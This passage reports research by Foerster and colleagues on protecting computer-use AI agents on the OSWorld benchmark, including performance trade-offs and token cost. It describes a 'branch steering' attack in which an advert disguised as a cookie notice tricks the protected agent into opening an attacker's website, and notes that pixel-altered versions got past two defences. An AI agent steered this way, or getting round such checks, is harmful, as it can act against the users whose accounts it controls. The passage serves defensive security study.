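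Foerster and colleagues report that their system kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. The figure is for 109 tasks, which matches the number that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed without protection. The protected agent completed 62 of them when it could try five plans per task and only the best result counted, but 31 (28%) with a single plan. In everyday use, something would have to identify the plan that worked, and trying several plans on a real account could send the same email more than once.

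They also report an improvement of up to 19% for small open models, but this too depends on how many plans the agent can try. UI-TARS, one such model, scored 24.4% without protection and 29.0% with it when the protected agent could try three plans. With one plan, its score works out at about 22%, slightly below the unprotected agent's. Protection also used 1.88 times as many tokens.

An attacker can still influence which branch the program takes, an attack Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. If the program includes a step for closing cookie notices, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can get the agent to click it and open the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues tried two defences, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to check the result. Versions of the attack, including one that used small pixel changes, got past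 both.

CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because the same click command could log in, delete a file or open an advertisement, depending on what is at that point on the screen. To find out which, the system has to interpret an image of the screen, so it again relies on a check that can misread images. However, the attacker can only misuse steps that the program already contains. Causing a bank transfer would take several coordinated deceptions, while opening the wrong website may take only one.
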